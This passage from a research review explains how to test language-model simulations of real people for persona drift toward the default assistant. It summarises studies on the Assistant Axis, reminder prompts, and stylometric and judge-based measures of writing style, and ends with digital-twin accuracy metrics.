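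In a smaller model from the same family, Li and colleagues tracked the share of attention that went to the instructions. This share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. If attention were spread evenly over the text, the share would shrink a little with every token. The published curves come from one of the model's many attention heads in 12 conversations. Li and colleagues reported that the decline in attention and the drift occurred together, and hypothesized a causal link.

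The paper also tests a method that increases the model's attention to its instructions. If the instructions' share of attention is *π*, the method replaces it with *π* to the power *k*, where *k* is between 0 and 1, and scales down the attention to everything else. With *k* = 0.5, a share of 0.04 becomes 0.2 and the rest falls from 0.96 to 0.8. The model then followed its instructions better but scored somewhat lower on a general knowledge test. Repeating the instructions also helped. Both results fit the hypothesis but don't prove it, because amplifying the instructions should make a model follow them more closely whatever had weakened their effect.

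Goal-oriented conversations eroded the fictional characters more than interviews of equal length did, so fading attention can't be the whole explanation if it depends only on length. An abrupt loss of character may also have a much simpler cause, such as missing instructions. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, studied Paul, an invented persona for a personal agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. After a series of automated check-ins, the agent began to treat Paul as somebody else. The software had been leaving out the persona's instructions whenever it resumed a session, and when Fraile Navarro reproduced this fault, 37 of 40 sessions failed. With the instructions present at every turn, none of 20 sessions failed, whether they contained one check-in or 15, so the repetitive check-ins had not crowded the persona out, as Fraile Navarro first suspected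 they had.

If a simulated sister suddenly reverts to the default assistant, the tester should check that the model is still receiving her profile. The Paul experiment counted obvious failures, such as rejecting the persona's name, so it does not rule out a slower loss of the persona's manner while the instructions are in place.

#### Training that rewards agreeable answers

Instructions losing influence could explain why a character weakens, but not why the assistant replaces it. Post-training is the obvious candidate, since it rewards helpful and agreeable replies. But a preference from training would be present from the first turn, so it explains the direction of the drift better than its timing. Both may contribute, with training determining what the model drifts toward and the instructions losing influence as the conversation grows.

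Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for this pull inside a model that was simulating users of a chatbot. They had the model, Qwen 3.5 9B, reflect on the same conversations from both the user's and the assistant's point of view. They then subtracted its average internal activity as the assistant from its average as the user. This gave a "user" direction, which pointed away from traits such as being accommodating and cooperative. In 100 simulated conversations of 20 to 40 messages, activity along this direction declined as the conversations went on, with all four kinds of instructions they tried.

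They also pushed the model along the user direction and compared its output with real users' conversations with a math tutor. When the model had no profile of the individual user, the push raised its similarity to that user from 2.61 to 2.73 on a scale from 1 to 5. When it had a profile of the user's writing style, the push lowered the similarity from 3.49 to 3.20. In that case, moving away from the assistant made the simulation more like users in general but less like the individual user. A simulation of someone's sister could likewise become less like an assistant without becoming more like her.

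Jeong and colleagues cite earlier work to attribute the bias to training, but they did not test that link. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* also suggests, without testing it, that a trained tendency to agree may pull models away from characters who depart from what people expect. A direct test would run the same long conversation with versions of a model from before and after post-training. If only the later version moved toward the assistant, post-training would be the likely cause.

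*Many Are My Names* (2026) gives a possible reason why the model reverts to the assistant. The study separated a model's internal activity into features and found that features for the assistant's own traits and identity stayed active while the model role-played, but not when it wrote characters in a story. On this account, the model adds a role to the assistant rather than replacing the assistant with it. A tester could explore this by having the model write the sister's lines as dialogue in a story. If the account is right, she should revert less there than in a chat.

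#### Imitation of the partner

In the experiment by Li and colleagues, each of the two chatbots drifted from its own instructions and gradually began to follow its partner's. For example, a model told to reply in French might become joyful because its partner was told to be joyful. The researchers also ran conversations in which the partner had no instructions, and concluded that the partner's instructions did not cause the model to drift from its own.

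Ko and Geiping measured imitation more fully, in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They first had each model debate a copy of itself to see where it ended up without outside influence. Then they paired different models and calculated what fraction of the distance each moved toward its partner's end point. GPT-4.1 nano moved 0.665 of the way on average, and Claude Haiku only 0.266. Claude Haiku's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. But imitation accounts for only part of where a model ends up, because every model also moved in other directions, by 0.73 to 0.89 of the distance between the two end points. Some of that other movement is probably chance variation in wording.

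Imitating a conversation partner leads to reversion only if the partner sounds like an assistant. A simulated sister who copies her brother's spelling drifts toward him instead, which the tester can detect by also comparing her messages with his.

Imitating the partner can't explain the results for the eight fictional characters, because their user's messages came from a fixed list. But a model can also imitate its own earlier replies. Each recipe or itinerary that Lestat writes in the style of an assistant stays in the history and becomes an example for the next reply. The Paul experiment suggests that the history does have this effect. The agent kept the persona in all 20 sessions where the instructions disappeared after a conversation rich in Paul's character, but failed to keep it in all ten where they disappeared after a single automated check-in.

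### What the Assistant Axis measures

The tests so far mostly judge what a model writes. The Assistant Axis tracks how close the model is to its assistant character from its activations, which are the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. To find the axis, Lu and colleagues used five versions of the instructions for each of their 275 roles, and asked the model the same 240 questions every time. That made 1,200 replies per role. They discarded replies that did not express the role and averaged the activations over the rest, which left one long list of numbers for each role. They did the same for the model answering as itself. The axis is then

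*v* = (average activations as itself) − (average across the roles).

To place a turn on the axis, they averaged the activations over its tokens and projected the average onto *v* to measure how far the turn lies in that direction. Real models have thousands of activations, but this example uses two. Suppose the model's activations average (6, 1) when it responds as itself and (2, 4) across the roles. Then *v* = (4, −3), which has length 5. A turn with average activations (5, 2) has the projection (5 × 4 − 2 × 3) / 5 = 2.8. The projection is 4.2 for the model as itself and −0.8 for the average role, so this turn is 72% of the way from the average role to the assistant.

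Pushing a model's activations along the axis changes its behavior, which is good evidence that the axis does more than correlate with the assistant persona. Models pushed away from the assistant took on other identities more readily. When told to act as a debugger and asked its name, Qwen 3 32B normally gave its own name, but after a push away from the assistant it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience.

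However, the projection measures only how closely a simulation resembles the default assistant. A simulated sister and a simulated pirate could have the same score, so the projection can show that a simulation is becoming more like the assistant but not that it still resembles the person.

### Two opposite findings

Lu and colleagues used the axis to track three models with no assigned role through conversations of up to 15 turns, with other models playing the user. The three models stayed close to the assistant during coding and writing tasks but moved well away from it during therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Role-played characters, by contrast, moved toward the ordinary model.

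Different starting points are part of the explanation. A model with no role begins near the assistant end of the axis and has little room to move except away from it, while a model playing a vampire begins far from that end. If a conversation gradually weakens whatever character the model began with, both would drift toward the middle.

The content of the messages probably matters more. Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. Practical requests kept unprompted models near the assistant, while emotional confessions and questions about the model's inner life moved them away. The fictional characters faded most in conversations about recipes and itineraries, which are also practical requests, so such requests could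 pull a model playing a character toward the assistant.

This account is awkward for the example of the simulated sister. When her brother tells her about his bad day, his emotional confession should move the model away from the default assistant, although not necessarily toward her. A question about how to fix his laptop would be more likely to make the model revert to the assistant, so a test of reversion should include both kinds of message.

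Message content doesn't fully explain the fading, since the characters also faded in interviews about their own lives. A better test would send the same messages to the same model with and without a character and project both sets of replies onto the axis. If both sets converge on a new position, the conversation determines where the model ends up. If the character moves to where the model without a character started, the model is returning to its default. Tracking the character alone would not distinguish these outcomes.

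Ding and colleagues found that models became less assistant-like after long coding sessions, which may be compatible with Lu and colleagues' results because the two studies measured different replies. Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask about things such as the model's favorite programming language, and counted a direct answer as less assistant-like than a disclaimer. Lu and colleagues measured the replies to the coding requests themselves, in much shorter conversations. A model may still act as an ordinary assistant when it fixes a bug, even if it has become more willing to state its preferences.

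### Differences between models

Ding and colleagues put 23 models through the same coding session and scored their answers from 0 to 3. For 17 of the models, answers after the session scored at least 0.30 points lower than answers after meaningless filler. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest loss, 0.83 points, excluding one model that was tested at only a single point. One model scored 0.15 points higher after the session. Neither the company that made a model nor its use of extended reasoning predicted the result. Opus 4.1, from the same company as Haiku 4.5, lost almost nothing. In an extension from September 2026, Opus 5 lost 1.20 points, GPT-6 lost almost nothing, and Fable 5.1 was in between.

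The ranking of models by drift is more reliable than the absolute size of the drift. When five judge models scored the same answers in a larger set of sessions, they agreed on which models drifted more but disagreed about whether there was any loss on average. A tester who compares simulations built on different models should use the same judges throughout.

In Ko and Geiping's self-debates, each model settled into its own region of the embedding space, even when neither side had a position to defend. So no single default assistant can serve as a reference for every simulation. If a company moves the simulated sister to a new model, the tester has to measure the unprompted reference again.

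### Resets and reminders

Coding software often replaces the earlier part of a long session with a summary to save space. Ding and colleagues found little sign that this returns a model to its starting manner, with an average change of only 0.03 points across 169 replacements. The drift sets in early rather than building up, so a summary may carry over whatever caused it.

A short reminder worked much better. Inserting one exchange of about 78 tokens brought nearly all the models back close to the top of the scale. But the exchange described the model as an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, and several of the test questions were about preferences, so the reminder nearly supplied the answers. In separate tests of whether models followed formatting rules, an exchange that didn't mention identity worked just as well. The benefit may therefore come from any brief interruption with instructions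 on how to respond.

These reminders restored the assistant. For a simulated person, the reminder has to restore somebody else, and the closest evidence comes from the invented students with ADHD in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*. Across 1,200 conversations with four models, the researchers compared no reminder with three kinds:

| Reminder | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|
| Two sentences telling the model to remember its persona | 22–27% |
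| The full description of the persona | 35–38% |
| New instructions about the specific behaviors that had changed | 87% |

None of the reminders stopped the decline. When reminders came on a fixed schedule, scores fell, held roughly steady when a reminder arrived, and then fell again. Over intervals with a reminder, the average change was −0.55 points when the reminder was the two sentences and +0.82 when it was the full description. Over intervals without one, the average change was about −5 points for both, although this includes the steep drop at the start of every conversation. Waiting for a score to fall before sending a reminder worked no better overall than a fixed schedule.

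The full description partly restored the character, which is consistent with the idea that instructions lose influence as the conversation grows. Specific instructions worked better, which suggests that models also have trouble turning a general description into behavior that suits the current topic. But a second model wrote those instructions from the same 18 symptom ratings used for the final score, so the 87% may overstate how much of the character was restored.

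These corrections also aimed to restore the simulation's own early behavior. If the simulated sister gave too much advice in her first few replies, the same method would bring back the excess advice. A tester who has the real sister's messages could use those as the target instead. The study did not compare its simulated students with the unprompted model either, so their fading symptoms show drift but not necessarily reversion.

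A simulation that seems to have recovered may not have returned to its persona. After the agent in the Paul experiment lost its instructions, Fraile Navarro contradicted it, as the original user had done, and in about a third of the failed sessions it went back to chatting normally. In a larger follow-up, Fraile Navarro then asked the agents who was speaking. None of the 18 that seemed to have recovered identified themselves as Paul, compared with 15 of the 17 that had kept their instructions throughout. Restoring the instructions was more effective, and the agent spoke as Paul again in all five conversations where Fraile Navarro tried this.

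## Measuring writing style

In the earlier example, judges scored the sister on advice and enthusiasm. A tester can also measure her voice by counting features of her messages. Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, grew out of disputes over who wrote a text. Its methods measure how similar two texts are, so a tester can use them to compare a simulation's early and late messages with the target person's real ones. Most evidence on how well models score comes from single texts in the style of real people, such as blog posts and reviews. *Point of Order* is the main exception. It scored simulations of real officials at the beginning and end of long meetings.

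### Counting small words and habits

Function words, such as "the", "of", "but" and "just", hold sentences together. People need them for any subject and rarely choose them deliberately, so their frequencies depend more on the writer than noun frequencies do. In 1963, Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used function words to work out whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison had written the disputed *Federalist Papers*. Hamilton often wrote "upon", for example, while Madison hardly ever did.

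In private messages, a tester can also measure message length, the share of messages that start with a capital, and how often the writer splits a thought across several messages. Counting every run of three characters picks up habits such as "haha", "!!!" and missing apostrophes without anyone having to list them first. The text has to stay as the person typed it, because many programs convert text to lower case before counting, which would hide the sister's missing capitals.

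To turn the counts into a single score, *PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) used the cosine similarity between the frequencies of 60 function words in real and imitated blog posts. A model that had read nothing by the author scored 0.741, and the best of three imitation methods scored 0.761. The gap is probably small partly because cosine similarity is dominated by very common words, such as "the", which everyone uses often.

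Burrows's Delta, named after the literary scholar John Burrows, gives every word the same weight. It first expresses each word's frequency as a distance from the average of a comparison group, measured in standard deviations. If *fᵢ*(*X*) is the frequency of word *i* in text *X*, and *μᵢ* and *σᵢ* are the group's average and standard deviation for that word, then

*zᵢ*(*X*) = (*fᵢ*(*X*) − *μᵢ*) / *σᵢ*.

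Delta is the mean absolute difference between two texts' standardized frequencies over *n* words:

Δ(*X*, *Y*) = (1/*n*) Σ |*zᵢ*(*X*) − *zᵢ*(*Y*)|.

The group average cancels out in the subtraction, so only the group's standard deviation affects the result. Here are made-up frequencies per 1,000 words, with the sister's friends as the comparison group.

| Word | Standard deviation among friends | The sister | Simulation, early | Simulation, late |
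|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 5 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| just | 2 | 12 | 9 | 8 |
| you | 4 | 20 | 22 | 32 |

Early in the conversation, the three differences from the sister are 5/5 = 1, 3/2 = 1.5 and 2/4 = 0.5, so their mean, Delta, is 1.0. Later the differences are 2, 2 and 3, and Delta is 2.33. The largest change is in "you", which is consistent with the simulation having started to give advice. Real applications use a hundred or more words, so no single word has much effect on Delta.

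They also need a lot of text. At 12 uses per 1,000 words, the sister would write "just" about six times in 500 words. If each use were independent, the standard deviation of that count would be √6, or about 2.4 uses. That is almost 5 uses per 1,000 words, or 2.4 of the units that Delta averages. The late gap for "just" in the table is smaller than that. In 20,000 words, the standard deviation of the rate falls to about 0.4 units, so a tester has to pool late messages from many conversations.

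Chance differences also raise Delta, because it uses absolute values, which cannot cancel out. A short sample will look further from the sister than a long one, even if she wrote both. The early and late samples should therefore contain the same number of words. The tester should also compare two samples of that size from the sister's own messages to see how large Delta is when the author is the same.

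### Learned measures of authorship

A tester can use a style embedding instead of choosing which features to count. A style embedding is trained to give similar lists of numbers to texts by the same author, rather than to texts with the same meaning. *Understanding writing style in social media with a supervised contrastively pre-trained transformer* (2023) states the ideal as a cosine similarity of 1 for two texts by the same author and 0 for texts by different authors.

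People write repeatedly about the same subjects, so an embedding could learn that two posts about sourdough share an author without learning anything about style. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025) addresses this by training on sets of three texts: two by one author from different conversations, and one by someone else from the same conversation as one of them. To match the two texts by the same author, the embedding cannot rely on subject. LUAR, a widely used embedding trained on millions of Reddit posts, does not fully separate style from subject, and *StyleDistance* (2024) cautions against using it to score style alone.

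Style embeddings can be used for authorship verification, which means testing whether two texts have the same author. This requires a threshold for how similar the texts must be. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, set one using real Amazon reviews of about 700 words. The LUAR distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, averaged 0.197 for two reviews by the same person and 0.371 for reviews by different people. A threshold of 0.265 best separated same-author pairs from different-author pairs.

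Authorship attribution is the task of identifying which of several candidates wrote a text. An attribution model usually assigns every text to one of the candidates, even if a simulated sister's messages start to sound like nobody in particular. A tester can therefore include the unprompted language model as a candidate, along with the sister, her brother and a few friends. If the simulation's early messages are attributed to the sister and its late ones to the unprompted model, that is evidence of reversion.

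LUAR also distinguishes writers better when it has more text. Sawant measured how often it rated two random real posts by one blogger as more similar than two by different bloggers. It did so 76% of the time with single posts, where guessing would give 50%, and 96% of the time with five posts pooled on each side. The posts averaged 207 words, so five of them are about as long as a hundred ten-word chat messages.

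Perplexity works differently, because it scores the person's real words rather than the simulation's. The tester gives the model some held-out text and records the probability that it assigned to each token before seeing it. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p_N*, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*).

If a model assigns three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A lower perplexity means the model gave the person's words higher probability. Perplexities are comparable only between models that split text into tokens the same way.

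### Simulated officials in long meetings

*Point of Order* used all three kinds of measure on simulations of real people. The researchers transcribed recordings of public meetings of the District of Columbia Court of Appeals, the Albemarle County School Board in Virginia and the Waipā District Council in New Zealand. They then had GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B simulate the participants. The prompted versions were given only a profile, sample remarks and statistics such as how often the official asks questions. The fine-tuned versions were also trained on the transcripts. In each simulated meeting, the officials spoke in a fixed order and worked through an agenda until a simulated clock ran out.

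For each official, the researchers trained a classifier to tell that official's real turns from those of colleagues. The classifier fool rate is the share of simulated turns that this classifier accepts as the official's. Speaker attribution accuracy is the share of simulated turns that a single classifier, choosing among all the officials in the group, assigns to the intended one. A polite request for staff to explain the budget might sound like any of four board members and raise all their fool rates, but the attribution classifier can assign it to only one of them.

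| Model | Version | Fool rate | Attribution accuracy | Change in fool rate | Change in attribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | Prompted | 0.26 | 0.16 | −0.06 | −0.18 |
| GPT-OSS | Fine-tuned | 0.51 | 0.23 | +0.07 | −0.05 |
| Llama | Prompted | 0.38 | 0.20 | +0.03 | −0.04 |
| Llama | Fine-tuned | 0.58 | 0.28 | +0.02 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | Prompted | 0.33 | 0.15 | +0.03 | −0.10 |
| Qwen | Fine-tuned | 0.56 | 0.31 | +0.05 | +0.10 |

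The changes are differences between the first and final tenths of a simulated meeting. The table leaves out versions whose transcripts also had labels for what each turn did, such as proposing a motion. In those versions, fine-tuned models again beat prompted ones on both scores.

Fine-tuning clearly made the simulations more like the officials, but the scores are hard to interpret without knowing the lowest and highest scores to expect. There were six judges, seven board members and eight councillors, so guessing would give an attribution accuracy of between 0.13 and 0.17. The prompted models scored barely above that. Their accuracy could hardly fall, so the small change in prompted Llama's score is weak evidence of stability.

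For the fool rate, the ceiling is the share of an official's own held-out turns that the classifier accepts, which averages about 0.87 across the 21 officials. The floor is the share of other people's turns that it accepts, which varies much more. Going by the published accuracy figures, the classifier for one judge, Deahl, accepted more than half of the other judges' turns, while the classifier for Graham Paige, who chaired the school board, accepted only about 8% of other members' turns. A fool rate of 0.38 would therefore be bad for a simulated Deahl but a fairly good start for a simulated Paige.

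The paper defines the sign of the changes inconsistently. In its text, as in the table above, a negative number means the score fell over the meeting. The caption of one appendix figure defines the change as early minus late, which would turn every decline into an improvement. The caption is probably wrong, since both the main text and the appendix explain the fine-tuned models' positive changes as later turns becoming easier to attribute. Either way, the absolute change is smaller after fine-tuning.

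If negative numbers do mean a decline, the prompted versions of GPT-OSS and Qwen became less distinctive. But those two changes have standard errors of 0.10 and 0.13 and are based on only three sets of meetings, so neither is clear evidence of drift. The largest declines were in the court simulations, where prompted GPT-OSS fell by 0.38. But a tenth of a meeting is not much text. The clock advanced by one minute per turn plus one minute per 100 words, so an hour-long hearing with 50-word turns would contain 40 turns, and its first tenth would contain only four.

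The content of a meeting also changes from start to finish. In one simulated school board meeting, Paige, the chair, opens by reading a long legal notice about why the board is meeting online. A classifier could attribute that notice to Paige however it is worded, because the chair reads it. The end of the meeting may contain no such clue, so attribution accuracy would fall without any change in style.

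The models saw only the latest 1,024 tokens of a meeting, or roughly 750 words. They therefore never had a long history in view alongside their instructions, which is one suspected cause of drift. The results can show errors that carry over from one turn to the next, but not how a simulated person changes over an hour of chat when the model can still see all of it.

The absolute scores are less certain than the ranking. For fine-tuned models with labeled turns, attribution accuracy in the main results averages 0.28, but an appendix gives 0.45. Fine-tuned models score highest in both.

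Perplexity also improved with fine-tuning, falling from 26.4 to 13.5 for GPT-OSS, from 15.1 to 8.5 for Llama and from 19.3 to 8.5 for Qwen. But it did not always move in line with the other measures. When the researchers removed all instructions from the prompted models, average perplexity improved slightly, from 20.4 to 18.2, while the fool rate fell from 0.29 to 0.08. Perplexity alone is therefore a poor test of a simulation, because a model can predict an official's next words from the surrounding transcript and still be unable to speak as that official unaided.

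Crowdworkers who saw a real four-turn excerpt next to a simulated one picked the real one only 45.5% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The simulations sounded like real meetings, even though the attribution classifier matched at most a third of their turns to the right official.

### How well models imitate ordinary writers

Studies of imitation in single texts show how much of a person's style a model captures before drift can begin, but they can't measure drift.

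*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto et al., 2025) tested how well six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, imitate the writing of 400 real authors. Each model received five samples of an author's writing and a neutral summary of another text by the same author, then wrote a new version of that text in the author's style. Authorship verification models classified whether the imitation and the original had the same author. For comparison, four of the six models also wrote from the summary alone.

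| Type of writing | Authors | Accepted, with five samples | Accepted, with no samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 50 | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Emails | 150 | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Forum posts | 100 | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blogs | 100 | 17–21% | 8–10% |

The column with no samples is a baseline without the person, apart from any information about them in the summary. On news, models that had never seen the journalist's writing succeeded 93% of the time, so the 95% in the first column is weak evidence that models imitated the journalist's style. The verification models must have been responding mostly to the subject and to the conventions of news. The imitating models did far worse on blogs and forum posts, which are closer to private messages.

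Scores changed little as the number of samples rose from two to ten. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made the imitations worse. For emails, an attribution model ranked the real author among its top five candidates for 36% of these imitations, down from 69%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a narrow set of samples shows less of the author's range. If so, this is a problem for simulations that use retrieval. When the brother asks the simulated sister about his laptop, the software may retrieve five messages about laptops that contain very little of her humor.

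Sample posts can improve a model's imitation of a person only slightly, as Sawant found when testing Qwen 3 32B on 50 bloggers. Sawant measured similarity with LUAR, pooling five texts on each side of the comparison. Real posts by the same blogger scored 0.756, and real posts by two different bloggers scored 0.626. The model's imitations scored 0.484 with no information about the author and 0.508 with five sample posts, so even with samples they were less similar to the blogger's writing than a randomly chosen other blogger's posts were. The samples closed about 9% of the gap between the model's score without author information and the real blogger's score.

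But the model did use the samples. When Sawant compared imitations only with one another, LUAR scored two imitations of the same blogger as more alike than imitations of two different bloggers 92% of the time. The model varied its style to suit the author but stayed within its own range. This suggests that a tester could also look for drift by having the same model simulate the sister and several of her friends, then checking whether LUAR can still tell them apart at turn 40. If it can't, the simulations have lost what made them different. This test would measure how distinct the simulations are from one another, not how closely they match the real people.

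Gupta and Ishihara tested newer models in December 2025 and January 2026. From 2,144 Amazon reviewers, they chose the 100 whose reviews were most consistent in style, which should have made them easy to imitate. Each model read three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in all, and wrote another about a different kind of product. It did this with two sets of each person's reviews and two versions of the instructions, producing 400 reviews. Gupta and Ishihara counted an imitation as successful if its LUAR distance from the person's reviews was below 0.265.

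| Model | Average distance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.300 | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.377 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.435 | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.449 | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.484 | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.490 | 1.5% |

Five of the six were at least as far from the reviewer as a random stranger would be on average (a distance of 0.371). Gemini's lead came largely from copying. Under each version of the instructions, its reviews contained about 700 sentences that matched the samples exactly, compared with 58 exact matches between the reviewers' own two sets of reviews. One copied sentence was "And THAT is all that matters to me". Explicitly banning copying made little difference.

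The other models had the opposite fault of repeating the reviewers' phrases less than the reviewers themselves did. Pet phrases are part of how people write, so a simulation that never reuses them is also unlike the person.

These results give no sign that newer models are much better at this. The two studies used different authors, kinds of writing and tests, so their percentages can't be compared directly. But the older models failed most often on informal writing, and most of the newer ones failed almost completely on informal reviews by unusually consistent people. A fair test of progress would rerun the 2025 test with current models. The comparison also doesn't cover models released after January 2026. Both studies relied on writing samples in the instructions, but the fine-tuned simulations of officials in *Point of Order* suggest that further training can achieve more.

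### What can distort a style score

Topic and length are the most obvious problems, and a tester can control for both by matching the samples. The instructions can also leak style into the test. Sawant first asked models to continue from the opening sentence of a real post, with no other information about the blogger. A judge model accepted half of the results as the blogger's work. When a neutral summary replaced the opening sentence, the share fell to 22%. In a chat, the brother's messages can leak his sister's style in a similar way if he quotes her or uses the same slang.

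Differences in formatting are easy to overlook. Gupta and Ishihara trained a classifier to tell the reviewers from the six models, and it recognized human reviews more than 95% of the time. Its most useful words included "I've", "don't" and "you're", and several of these contractions appear twice in the list, probably because the classifier treated straight and curly apostrophes as different characters. If the sister's phone types one kind and the simulation the other, a classifier could tell them apart perfectly without learning anything about how she writes. A tester should convert such characters to one form in both sets of messages, but keep the habits that are really hers.

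A person's style also depends on the listener, and *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) represents each author's style as a mixture that varies with context. The sister's messages to her brother may resemble a friend's messages more than they resemble her own messages to her landlord. If too few of her messages to her brother survive for a fair comparison, the tester can measure how much her style shifts between other listeners and treat any smaller difference between the model's messages and hers as inconclusive.

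Exaggerated habits, like the extra emojis that friends noticed in one simulation, can raise a simulation's fool rate while making it sound wrong. Suppose the sister writes "lol" in 20% of her messages and her friends write it in 5% of theirs. If there are as many messages from her as from her friends, a message with "lol" is four times as likely to be hers as a friend's, so a classifier is right to lean toward attributing it to her. A simulation that put "lol" in every message would have a higher fool rate than the sister. Delta would detect this, because it compares rates and penalizes overuse as much as underuse.

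The target for a fool rate is therefore the person's own rate, not 1. In *Point of Order*, removing the behavioral statistics from the instructions of fine-tuned models raised the fool rate from 0.64 to 0.89, slightly above the officials' own average of about 0.87. We can't tell from the fool rate alone whether those simulations were excellent or caricatures.

The same thing can happen when a builder improves a simulation by watching its score. In one of Sawant's tests, a judge model read an author's posts, listed five distinctive traits and checked whether new texts showed them. Imitations based on a written profile of the author showed 54% of the traits, compared with 43% for the author's own unseen posts. The model that wrote the profile had also read the posts and picked out noticeable features, so these imitations were in effect written to match the judge's checklist. Across 1,000 imitations,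 the trait scores had almost no correlation with LUAR similarity (0.013).

A tester should therefore use a measure that the builder did not use. Switching to another style embedding helps only to a limited extent, because *Consistent yet Contextual* found that six such embeddings captured largely overlapping information. Counts of function words, or a classifier trained on messages the builder has never seen, would be more independent. The tester should also check separately for copying, since a simulation that repeats the sister's old messages word for word will score well on nearly every measure of style.

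### Language models as judges of style

Many researchers skip these calculations and ask a language model whether a text sounds like the person. This is convenient because the model can work with short texts and explain its answer. How well it works depends heavily on the kind of writing.

Abbas gave GPT-4o 600 passages written by people, each with two continuations, one by the same person and one by a model, and asked it to pick the human one. A style embedding did the same task by choosing the continuation more similar to the passage. When GPT-4o had written the model continuations, the embedding was right 82% of the time and GPT-4o 68%. When a Llama model had written them, the two were about equally accurate.

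Accuracy varied widely by genre. On fiction, with continuations by GPT-4o, the judge was 96% accurate and the embedding 70%. On podcast transcripts, the embedding was right every time and the judge only 33% of the time, so the judge usually mistook its own writing for the human's. Spoken language is closer to a private chat than fiction is, so the judge may also do poorly on a simulated sister. But the embedding's perfect score may be partly due to quirks of automatic transcripts, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

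*Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) reports better results for judge models. GPT-4.1 was the most accurate measure of style overall, at 81.5%. Accuracy fell by 11.3% for judge models and 38.3% for style embeddings between the easiest test and one with model-written texts. A drift test consists largely of model-written text, so an embedding that is accurate on human authors may not work there.

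*PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models and people could identify the speaker in a short exchange, given descriptions of four or five candidates. Most of the dialogue came from novels and scripts, and the researchers kept only exchanges that were difficult for an earlier model. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time. Twenty volunteers averaged 90.8% on a sample of exchanges that another model had confidently got wrong.

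One of the errors involved a Harry Potter scene in which Harry wonders why Ron doesn't understand something, and someone answers him calmly and reasonably. Gemini chose Hermione because the tone did not suit Ron's usual temper, but people could tell from the context that Ron was speaking. A judge of simulations that relied on such a stereotype would mark down the real sister on a day when she was patient, and reward a simulation that was always sarcastic. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but a tester should check whether they do.

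Judge models can also be inconsistent. When Sawant had the judge model list the traits of the same ten authors three times, two lists shared an average of only 22% of the traits that appeared in either. If a tester lets the judge draw up a new list for the late part of a conversation, a change in the score may come from the new list rather than from drift. The tester should choose the list, the judge model and its instructions before the first measurement, and keep them the same throughout.

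The most direct check is to mix real messages in with the simulated ones without telling the judge. Some should be the sister's and some a friend's, from both early and late in real conversations. In Sawant's study, a judge assessed whether the same person could have written two texts. The answer was yes for only 30% of pairs by the same blogger, 7% of pairs by different bloggers, and 36% of one method's imitations. Without the 30% for real posts, the 36% would have looked like a poor result for the simulation, but the larger problem was that the judge usually failed to recognize the author.

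## Testing beliefs and choices against the person's own answers

A simulation could copy the sister's jokes and missing capital letters and still get her views on money, religion or her landlord wrong. If she is available, a tester can check by asking her and the simulation the same questions. Researchers have made this comparison with thousands of people, but almost always with questionnaires and short tasks rather than conversations. Their results therefore measure fidelity at the first turn, which matters for drift because it limits how much fidelity the simulation can later lose.

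### Asking the same person twice

In the basic experiment, researchers collect a person's answers to many questions, build the simulation from some of the answers and have it predict the rest. Some weeks later, they ask the person the questions whose answers it predicted again, to see how stable those answers are.

In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment with 2,058 Americans and published the data. Each person answered 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and handling of money, which took about 2.4 hours over four sessions. The researchers repeated 88 of the questions in the last session, all from a shopping task and classic experiments on biased judgment. GPT-4.1 mini then predicted each person's answers to those 88 from their other answers. Researchers call such simulations "digital twins".

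A yes-or-no prediction is either right or wrong. For a question with a scale, the score depends on how far off the prediction is:

accuracy = 1 − |simulation's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale.

If the sister picks 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the simulation picks 6, its accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. This scoring is generous, and even random answers scored 59.17% in the experiment. The simulations scored 71.72%. The people's retest agreement, which is their accuracy when scored against their own earlier answers, was 81.72%.

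It would be unfair to expect a simulation to predict the sister better than she predicts herself, so researchers often report normalized accuracy:

normalized accuracy = simulation's accuracy / retest agreement.

Here it is 71.72 / 81.72, or 0.88. The weakness of this ratio is that it has a ceiling but no floor. A model that has never heard of the sister still knows that most people like holidays and dislike parking fines, so it can answer many questions correctly on her behalf. The no-person baseline measures how many. A better score is the share of the distance between floor and ceiling that the simulation covers:

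share of the gap = (accuracy − no-person baseline) / (retest agreement − no-person baseline).

Suppose a simulation of the sister is 70% accurate, her retest agreement is 80% and the no-person baseline is 66%. Normalized accuracy is 70 / 80, or 0.875, but this overstates how much of her the simulation captured, because the model would have scored 66 / 80, or 0.825, without any information about her. That information raised accuracy by 4 points out of a possible 14, so the share of the gap is 0.29.

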